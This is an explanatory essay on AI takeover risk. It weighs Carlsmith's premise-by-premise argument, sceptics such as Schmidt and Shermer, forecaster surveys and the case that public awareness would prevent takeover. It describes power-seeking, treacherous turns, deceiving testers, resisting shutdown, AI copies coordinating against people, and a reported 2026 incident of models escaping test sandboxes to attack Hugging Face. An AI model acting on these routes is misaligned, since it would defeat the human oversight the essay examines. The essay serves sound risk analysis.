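# Could AI systems take control, and would public awareness of the danger prevent it?

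## What an AI takeover would be, and why many people doubt it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines might take control, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that he cited an older source, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. For decades the subject was discussed mostly by novelists, film-makers and a small number of researchers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax.

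The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which are programs that can do many kinds of work after developers train them on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model becomes an agent when people give it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

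A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Its aims are the results its behaviour tends to bring about, and the term implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. "Misaligned" also has looser uses, which cause confusion. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that researchers all call alignment. Under "task reliability", a chatbot that invents facts is misaligned. Under "social judiciousness", so is a recommender system that polarises its users, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. Under "takeover avoidance", a system is misaligned if it steers the world towards results people do not want. This third ideal can conflict with the other two. For example, stopping a model from inventing facts makes it more useful but also more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its aims are wrong. According to *Preparing for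 the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control.

### Four things that are not takeovers

Loss of control is the concept closest to an AI takeover. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it may be local and last an afternoon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it broadly enough to include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its operators intended.

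Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared these definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, and proposed a scale instead. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that people contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though this may take great resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. A takeover would rank at the top of the persistence axis. It fits the severity axis less well, because the standard example of strict loss of control is extinction, and Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain to place.

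Human misuse of AI is different from an AI takeover. If a gang orders an agent to rob a bank and the agent obeys, the gang is in charge. But misuse can start a takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

A coup by people who use AI also leaves people in charge, however few. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the overthrow of Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973 as its historical parallel for a sudden AI takeover. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 per cent six months earlier, but that did not stop the army from defecting. The study acknowledges that, unlike an AI takeover, humans conducted that coup from start to finish. This difference also affects how easily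 a takeover could be reversed, because the members of a junta grow old, quarrel and need others to obey them. If a small group ruled through AI systems and then found that it could not overrule them, its coup would have become an AI takeover.

Then there is extinction, which popular discussion often treats as the same thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives literal extinction and permanent disempowerment separate headings, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) turns the separation into mathematics. It sets the clock to zero at the moment of takeover and writes the probability that humans are still alive at time t as

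M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds),

where m(s) is the risk of extinction at each moment s. If m is zero throughout, M stays at 1 and people live on indefinitely under systems they do not control. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year would make extinction certain in the end, with an expected wait of a century. If the risk fades fast enough, humanity has some chance of surviving for good. Which of these follows depends, in the paper's account, on the goals of the AI: whether it cares about human flourishing in the long run, has a correct picture of what that is, and can revise the picture. So a takeover need not kill anyone.

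Conversely, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, through disruption alone. If AI agents wrecked payment systems and power grids and left no human or machine able to run them, the result would be a catastrophe but not a takeover.

### Three test cases

Suppose an agent breaks into one company's servers and copies files for two days before engineers find it and cut it off. This is a local loss of control. The agent's developers lose control of it for those two days, and the company may suffer badly, but the agent decides nothing important for anyone else, and people stop it when they choose to.

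Now suppose that AI systems run most of an economy. They set prices, decide who gets credit, route freight and draft the rules that ministers sign. Voters come to dislike the results and elect a party that promises to take the work back. It does, and this causes a deep recession. This is not a takeover either, because the voters kept the decisive power throughout. In a takeover, taking back control would be impossible, not just extremely costly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both "extremely costly" and "impossible" in one definition, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between them.

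The third case has the same economy, election and new law, but the AI systems that would have to carry out the law don't do so. The officials who knew how to do the work by hand have retired, and the army gets its fuel through the same systems. In this case AI has taken over, although it used no violence and the takeover has no clear date.

The second and third economies may look identical from outside until somebody tries to change course, so the test is hard to apply in advance. The definition also does not settle the case where voters in the third economy never object. Nothing then happens against their wishes, but they have lost the means to act if their wishes change. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes this kind of permanence when it says that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, and may instead lock in anything from a dystopia to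 the complete marginalisation of humanity.

### Abrupt or gradual, one system or many

Researchers who expect a takeover disagree about what it would look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, thinks a single superintelligence could win quickly because it would think so much faster than its opponents. He calculated that a mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would get through a subjective year in 31 seconds. The forecaster Tom Davidson describes a slower takeover, though still fast by ordinary standards. In his model, as summarised in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

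How quickly a takeover happens is a separate question from how many AI systems take part. Many agents could act together in an afternoon, and one developer's system could spread through an economy over twenty years. *The Polarity Problem* argues that people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one, since humans would be less likely to end up disempowered. Rivals might check one another. This is less reassuring if the systems are not independent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time, so a million copies of one model could provide much less independence than one would expect from their number.

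The speed of a takeover would affect whether people could respond. An abrupt one would leave little time to notice it, while a gradual one would leave plenty of time but also let people come to depend on the AI systems.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now write software, operate computers and divide a research task among subordinate agents that work in parallel. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that they failed reliably on longer tasks and lacked the sustained autonomy that a serious loss of control would require. It also noted that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Part of that judgement was out of date within half a year. Over the summer, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure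 testing spaces, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a system with frontier-level skill in cyberattack that researchers should monitor continuously, in case such systems come to power fully autonomous hackers. In September, China's minister of state security named the same model as a threat. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the first test case. To reach the third, a system would have to combine deception, long planning and resistance to countermeasures, and sustain all of this in the real world against people trying to stop it.

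### The sceptics' reply

Most people first met the idea of an AI takeover in films. Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?* describes the usual plot: machines rise, humanity resists, and humans regain control through resourcefulness or luck. This plot encourages doubt because a robot army sounds silly and would be easy to see coming. But a takeover, by definition, doesn't require robots. The capabilities that *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as relevant include persuading people, deceiving them and self-copying, all of which software can do without a body. Fierce Network prefers the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which the machines consolidate control and keep it, and says the real danger lies in infrastructure that people depend on too much to turn off.

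Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, gave the best-known version of the sceptical reply in 2016, when an interviewer at a conference in Stockholm asked him about the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking* records his answer: "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He then imagined people racing to switch machines off while the AI moved from one computer to the next, and concluded, "It's a movie." Fortune (2016) reported that at another event that year he suggested AI might even help people notice, as a "defensive shield" that spots and isolates abnormal activity on the world's networks.

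Schmidt said that the state of the earth did not *currently* support such scenarios, but his emphasis later shifted. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports that by December 2024 he thought people should seriously consider unplugging a system once it could improve itself, and that somebody had better keep a hand on the plug. He still relied on the plug, but now added that people must make sure the AI could not interfere with it.

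Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a fuller case in 2017 in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. His main argument came from the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five conditions that must all hold for a disaster to happen. People must build AI equal to a human, and that AI must come to understand fully how it works and then improve itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence must start to consume resources, by accident or malice, and people must fail to shut it down. If each condition had a 50 per cent chance of being met given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent.

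This is a good reason to distrust any single vivid story, but it is weaker as an estimate of the total risk. The steps are not independent, since an AI that had made itself superintelligent would presumably also be harder to unplug. The chain also describes only one route, and the third test case does not require a self-improving superintelligence. Shermer's other main point was that AI had developed more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at every stage. That was a fair reading of the record in 2017, but it is much harder to defend after 2026.

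Trump dismisses the idea for different reasons. "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax," he wrote on 14 September 2026, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). In another post he mocked the notion that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he questioned AI leaders' motives, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. According to RTL Today, he also insisted that the United States must not lose an AI race with China. It is reasonable to question the industry's motives, but they don't determine what AI systems can do.

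Trump's position is also hard to reconcile with Schmidt's. Schmidt allowed, at least for argument's sake, that machines might become dangerous and trusted people to notice, whereas Trump told people there was no danger. If awareness is the safeguard, it matters a good deal whether those with the authority to act believe the warnings.

Some experts, like some executives and politicians, doubt that AI will take control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible because they expect either that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Other experts think even human extinction is plausible. The two groups disagree about how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

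Schmidt's question combines two claims. The first, the awareness argument, is that a takeover will not happen because people know of the danger and would act to stop it. The second is that if a takeover did begin, people could end it by shutting the systems down. A sceptic needs only one of these to be true. People who always stopped dangerous systems early would never need to shut one down during a takeover, and noticing the danger late would not matter if shutdown always worked. Anyone who fears a takeover therefore has to explain how both could fail together. However, the second claim depends on the first, because even if shutdown works, somebody has to decide to use it.

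Those who are concerned reply that competition will push companies and states to keep building and running systems they know to be dangerous, because whoever stops alone falls behind. They also argue that as AI is gradually deployed, people will lose influence step by step, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. People will also become so dependent on AI, they argue, that by the time the danger is clear, they will no longer be willing or able to switch it off.

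## The case that a takeover is possible, premise by premise

The best-known step-by-step argument for how today's AI systems could lead to a takeover is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that people who reject the conclusion can say which premise they doubt.

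The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans using a model of the world, and carry them out. That model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The danger he has in mind is power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, access or influence because these help with many different goals.

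### The six premises and their product

Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. Multiplying the probabilities from the top of the column down to a given row therefore gives the chance that every premise up to and including that row comes true by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
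| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in this way and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
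| Catastrophe: this loss of power drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and said he would add a point or two for cases of power-seeking that do not fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. He warned readers not to rely on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

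A takeover happens at the disempowerment step. The last premise is about how bad one would be, so leaving it out gives his original probability of a takeover, 5.4 per cent.

This argument has the same form as Michael Shermer's chain of five conditions, which gave about 3 per cent. Their totals are close, although Shermer used his to reassure people and Carlsmith used his to worry them. Multiplying many probabilities has known problems, some of which Carlsmith lists. People find it hard to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises, so they may underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. They also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the total. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This check is weak because he had tried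 to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith's framing pushes estimates of the risk too low. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. One could instead ask what would have to go right for the world to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that might also take many steps. Carlsmith has a doubt of his own that would lower the estimate. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that most visions of the future of this type turn out wrong.

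### Where human correction enters the sum

Carlsmith's calculation already allows for people noticing a takeover and stopping it. The disempowerment step assumes that misaligned systems have done over a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which gives people every reason to act. He put the chance that humanity would then lose power at 40 per cent, leaving a 60 per cent chance that it would not. A sceptic who relies on human correction at this stage therefore has to argue that 60 per cent is too low.

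The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 12.8 per cent. If the chance of disempowerment is only 5 per cent, because people nearly always bring the systems back under control, the total falls to 0.6 per cent, about an eighth of Carlsmith's estimate. If it is 90 per cent, the total rises to 11.6 per cent, a little more than double his estimate.

People could also correct the problem earlier. The damage premise holds only if people fail to respond adequately to warning shots, which are harmful or alarming incidents, short of catastrophe, that reveal a larger danger. Carlsmith gave this premise a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots. He also allowed for some correction in the difficulty premise, since he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and regulation, liability and public backlash to deter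 companies from deploying doubtful systems.

So the awareness argument affects three premises at once. Suppose two people accept Carlsmith's figures for feasibility, incentives and catastrophe but disagree about the other three. An optimist who puts difficulty and damage at 20 per cent each and disempowerment at 10 per cent gets an overall probability of 0.2 per cent. A pessimist who puts them at 80, 95 and 90 per cent gets 34 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 170, even though they agree about when powerful AI will arrive.

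### Whether the systems would have dangerous goals

Carlsmith's 20 per cent doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility that planning would not be very useful. Companies might need only collections of specialised tools that did not pursue goals.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, developed a stronger version of this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A utility maximiser is at one extreme. It always takes whichever action scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes, so it would have a use for almost any resource it could get. A thermostat is at the other extreme. A large class of systems falls in between. These tend to bring about some result but do not search for new and strange ways to do it. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number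 of "if this, then that" rules, none of which would lead it to buy the house next door.

She then argues that customers have a reason to avoid maximisers if these systems tend to do damage whenever someone specifies their goal slightly wrongly. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Some theorists reply that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to repair them, and so will drift towards maximising. Grace doubts that the repairs must have that effect. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it corrects itself by becoming indifferent between oranges and pears, its preferences are still circular.

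Grace wrote that if she were right, most demand would be for systems that turn an input into an output, like the text and image generators of 2022, and training would never unexpectedly produce an agent. The first part now looks less accurate, given what agents can do, so there is less reason for doubt about planning. If feasibility and incentives are both certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, his total probability rises from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent.

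The rest of Grace's objection has held up better, since an agent can finish a week of programming without being anything like a maximiser. But Carlsmith avoided relying on maximisers for this reason, and his definition requires only that a system make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Grace also concedes that humans, though not perfect maximisers, already seem close enough to be alarming, and that the market would probably produce systems with stronger goals than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

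Strong goals need not be bad, and Grace's objection to the difficulty premise is that AI systems might learn human values well enough. Humans differ in what they value, so developers can aim for a range of acceptable values rather than one exact set. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does. She once saw a generator produce a face of neon green goo, and guesses that developers could make such failures very rare.

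The comparison with faces supports Grace's case only up to a point. A bad picture is harmless and easy to delete, but a rare failure in a powerful agent might be irreversible. An agent also changes the world it acts in, so it keeps meeting situations unlike its training data. Grace also allows that training might accidentally produce a system that models its own situation and behaves as its developers intend only until they release it. The comparison does not cover this kind of failure, in which the system's real goals could be almost anything.

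To deceive people in this way, a system would have to be able to tell when they were testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recasts Carlsmith's premises as a series of narrower claims, lists as a separate precondition that some systems will represent the fact that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith thought this kind of deception possible but "fairly specific", since it requires that the system's goals reach far enough ahead for deployment to matter and that nobody catches the deception. But he did not think deception was necessary, because companies might misjudge how well they could control a profitable system, or deploy one they knew to be risky because a rival was about to. He gave the difficulty premise a probability of 40 per cent, tied for the lowest of the six.

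### Why very different goals can favour power

A misaligned system might only fail at its job. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would also seek power, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They reasoned that some things are useful for almost any goal. Systems that search for a cancer drug, run a chain of shops or prove theorems have different goals, but all of them would get further with more computing power, more money and wider permissions, and none could make progress once switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because different goals converge on power as an instrument for achieving them. The argument does not depend on the system having ambition, resentment or a will to live.

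By the same reasoning, parties could come into conflict even if their goals are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, because everything could be a red cube. But if there is too little energy to finish both projects, each has a reason to take energy from the other.

Carlsmith thinks this makes AI different from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI system would actively work against the people trying to contain it, and it might be better at planning than they are.

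This shows that power would be useful to many systems, but a sceptic can accept that and still deny that total control would be worth the trouble. An agent asked to book a flight by Friday would gain nothing from controlling an airline, let alone a government, and trying to do so would probably get it switched off before it booked the flight. Grace notes that even a maximiser might have a goal that is easy to satisfy, or one that concerns only the near future. Humans are a reasonable comparison, since nearly everyone could use more money but very few people attempt a coup.

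Carlsmith accepts some of this, and includes short time horizons and limited abilities among his reasons for doubting the damage premise. The usual reply is that it is enough for some systems to have open-ended goals, and that people have commercial reasons to build those. A goal such as "maximise company revenue" can never be completed. In Grace's outline of the standard case, a system with that sole objective might benefit its owner for some time before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone else. Even a system with a modest goal can have reason to acquire extra resources if they make success more certain, though the last fraction of a per cent of certainty would rarely justify a dangerous gamble.

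How much of a gamble a takeover attempt would be also depends on how capable the system is. Most people who might like to run a country don't attempt a coup, because they would fail. A misaligned system might behave well for the same reason until it became capable enough to succeed, a change that researchers call a treacherous turn. Carlsmith adds that a system's incentives could shift even if its abilities did not, for example if other misaligned systems had already disrupted society so badly that the system no longer benefited from cooperating.

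### Whether AI systems could win

Suppose some deployed systems do seek power and cause great damage. The next question is why people would lose, since they would still have armies, laws and control of the electricity supply.

Carlsmith calls one common argument suggestive but "far from airtight": humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would dominate humans. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power seems to come largely from groups, accumulated knowledge and technology, and an AI system cleverer than any one person would face all of these at once. Unlike chimpanzees, which had no influence over human evolution, humans can also shape the AI systems they build.

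If power comes more from groups and technology than from individual brilliance, numbers matter, and AI systems could be very numerous. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks only whether an attack by AI systems could succeed, not why they might attack, and he assumes that no single system is better than a capable person working remotely at a computer.

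Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and his calculation depends on that difference. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work, so the developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

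AI systems have other advantages over a human population of the same size. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times as fast. That ratio does not measure how much faster AI thinks, since a model needs a vast number of operations for each step of reasoning. But software does not get tired or retire, and people can copy it. Every new copy of an improved model has the improvement, whereas a person who learns a skill has to teach it to others.

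Karnofsky's numbers rest on rough estimates of what human-level AI would cost, which he says he simplified. His conclusion doesn't need them to be exact, because a tenth as many copies would still outnumber any army. It depends much more on his assumption that the copies would coordinate against people. On Cold Takes he considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would balance one another. He replies that this fails if the systems share goals that conflict with human ones and are willing to cooperate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI against the total strength of humans. That is true, but the argument then depends mostly on whether the systems would share such goals and cooperate. Copies of one model might, but systems that rival firms trained for different purposes might have as little reason to trust one another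 as to trust people.

He also considers whether people could simply unplug the servers. He thinks this would hinder the AI systems, but that a large enough population of them would probably find a way to protect some computers from shutdown, for instance with the help of human allies. His more persuasive point is that people would do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. By the time a conflict began, AI systems might already be operating robots, vehicles and weapons throughout the economy.

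RAND, an American research organisation, has produced the most detailed study of whether AI could physically defeat humanity, though it looked only at extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed and worked on the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three began with the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

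The team concluded that nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction, because some people would probably survive and could rebuild even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either. A pandemic could in principle, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also thought that extremely powerful greenhouse gases, released on an industrial scale, could make the planet uninhabitable. None of this could happen by accident. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone.

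These results weaken the claim that a hostile AI would easily kill everyone. They are much weaker evidence against a takeover, which could leave billions of people alive. Survivors on a remote island would prevent extinction without regaining control of the world. An AI that ruled people also would not need to replace their labor, since they could keep running the power stations. But it would still need control of physical systems and some human help, and both would give people chances to notice what it was doing and refuse to cooperate.

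A different objection is that AI systems would have no reason to fight. The theory of comparative advantage, which economists trace to David Ricardo in 1817, shows that a stronger party can gain from trading with one that is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can produce one design or one repair. The system gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person trades each repair for five designs, both are better off. War would destroy a trading partner and risk the system's own destruction.

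Gains from trade are a real reason for peace when neither side can easily defeat the other, and they may be the best argument that moderately powerful AI systems would cooperate. But trade theory shows only that some exchange would benefit both sides, not that the weaker side would earn enough to live on. As AI systems became cheaper to copy, the price of a repair could fall below the price of the food that keeps the person doing it alive. Horses could still do some work after tractors arrived, but for most farmers that work no longer covered the cost of feeding them. The theory also assumes that each side keeps its property unless it agrees to sell. A system that could safely take the land and electricity that humans use would have to compare the gains from trade with the gains from taking them.

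Carlsmith considers a less friendly peace, in which people share power with a misaligned system because they cannot remove it or will not make the sacrifices needed to do so. He doubts this would last. A system with long-term goals that had already gained power against people's wishes would still have reasons to seek more, and would have opportunities to do so as long as it remained.

The remaining premise is that losing power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith is not convinced by the hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to see what is good and pursue it. If people program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing and will not lead it to see that it ought to win. He is less sure about other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that AI systems would themselves have good lives, and he thinks people may one day be right to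 share power with AI. But that should be an informed choice, and a takeover would take it away from them.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Other people's estimates vary more than Carlsmith's. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

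The institute then tried to find out why, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts in the field who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met in pairs by video to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

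Neither group changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could state the other's best arguments well. Their forecasts of AI's capabilities were also similar. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

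Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The change is small partly because someone who now believes the risk is 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later believing it is above 1 per cent.

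The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would change their minds. The concerned participants would learn most from whether alignment research made progress. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was closer to the evidence sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, so the 0.12 per cent figure may no longer reflect what the same people think.

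These figures are probabilities of existential catastrophe, not of takeover. The study counted a catastrophe as existential only if humanity died out, or if its economy or population collapsed for at least a million years. AI rule over eight billion healthy people would not qualify. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for this reason, moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover. The two groups' estimates were closer on a broader question covering a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being.

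More recent estimates have not settled the matter. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and that his team doubted such predictions were much use for policy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) quotes the blunter judgement that people who offer these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

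That judgement is well founded. Most evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has a record of predicting takeovers. The way a question is asked can also change the answers enormously. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in 2023, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of one in some number. The choice of participants matters too. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for the study of the two groups, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. Averaging such estimates would not remove a bias that the respondents share.

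The numbers are more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk. They show that well-informed people can agree that very powerful AI is coming and still differ more than a hundredfold about the danger. People who call themselves sceptics do not necessarily think the danger is negligible. One told the researchers that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond. On society's response, the sceptics expected people to solve the problems of alignment and control, while concerned participants feared that short-term incentives would make AI companies careless. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study,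 and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of the AI model GPT-4. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because the change in public attitudes made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely.

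## The argument that public awareness would prevent a takeover

The forecaster who went from 60 to 30 per cent had accepted part of the awareness argument: once the public takes the danger seriously, a takeover becomes less likely. The full argument goes further and concludes that a takeover will not happen. Eric Schmidt fitted it into a single question, but written out it has five premises:

1. People know in general that AI could take control.
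2. If a takeover began, somebody would recognise it in time.
3. Those who recognised it would be able to act, or to reach someone who could.
4. They would choose to act, whatever it cost them.
5. Their action would work.

The argument needs all five. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that an agent has been copying itself to outside servers. She has read about this danger for years and recognizes it, but she may have no authority to shut the agent down. Her managers, who do, may decide the evidence is ambiguous and that a launch on Monday matters more. Or they may shut down the company's own copy and leave the others running.

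Different people can satisfy different premises. The public might supply the general knowledge, a few specialists the recognition, and a minister or chief executive the power to act. This helps the argument, because not everyone has to be vigilant. But information then has to pass from the people who recognise the danger to the people who can act on it, and the second group has to believe the first.

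### Why forecasters may underrate human effort

The best support for the awareness argument comes from the philosopher Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Schubert argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, and so predict that people will sleepwalk into it. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental ruin, shortages of natural resources, or widespread computer failures in 2000, when programs that stored only the last two digits of a year would misread the date. Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, but people prevented it with determination and ingenuity.

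Schubert suggests two causes for the bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what someone would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. Someone who reads a warning as a prediction will think its author too gloomy. One of Schubert's readers made this point about Thomas Malthus, whom people often mock for predicting that the world would run out of food. Malthus said this would happen if population grew without limit, but he did not think that was inevitable.

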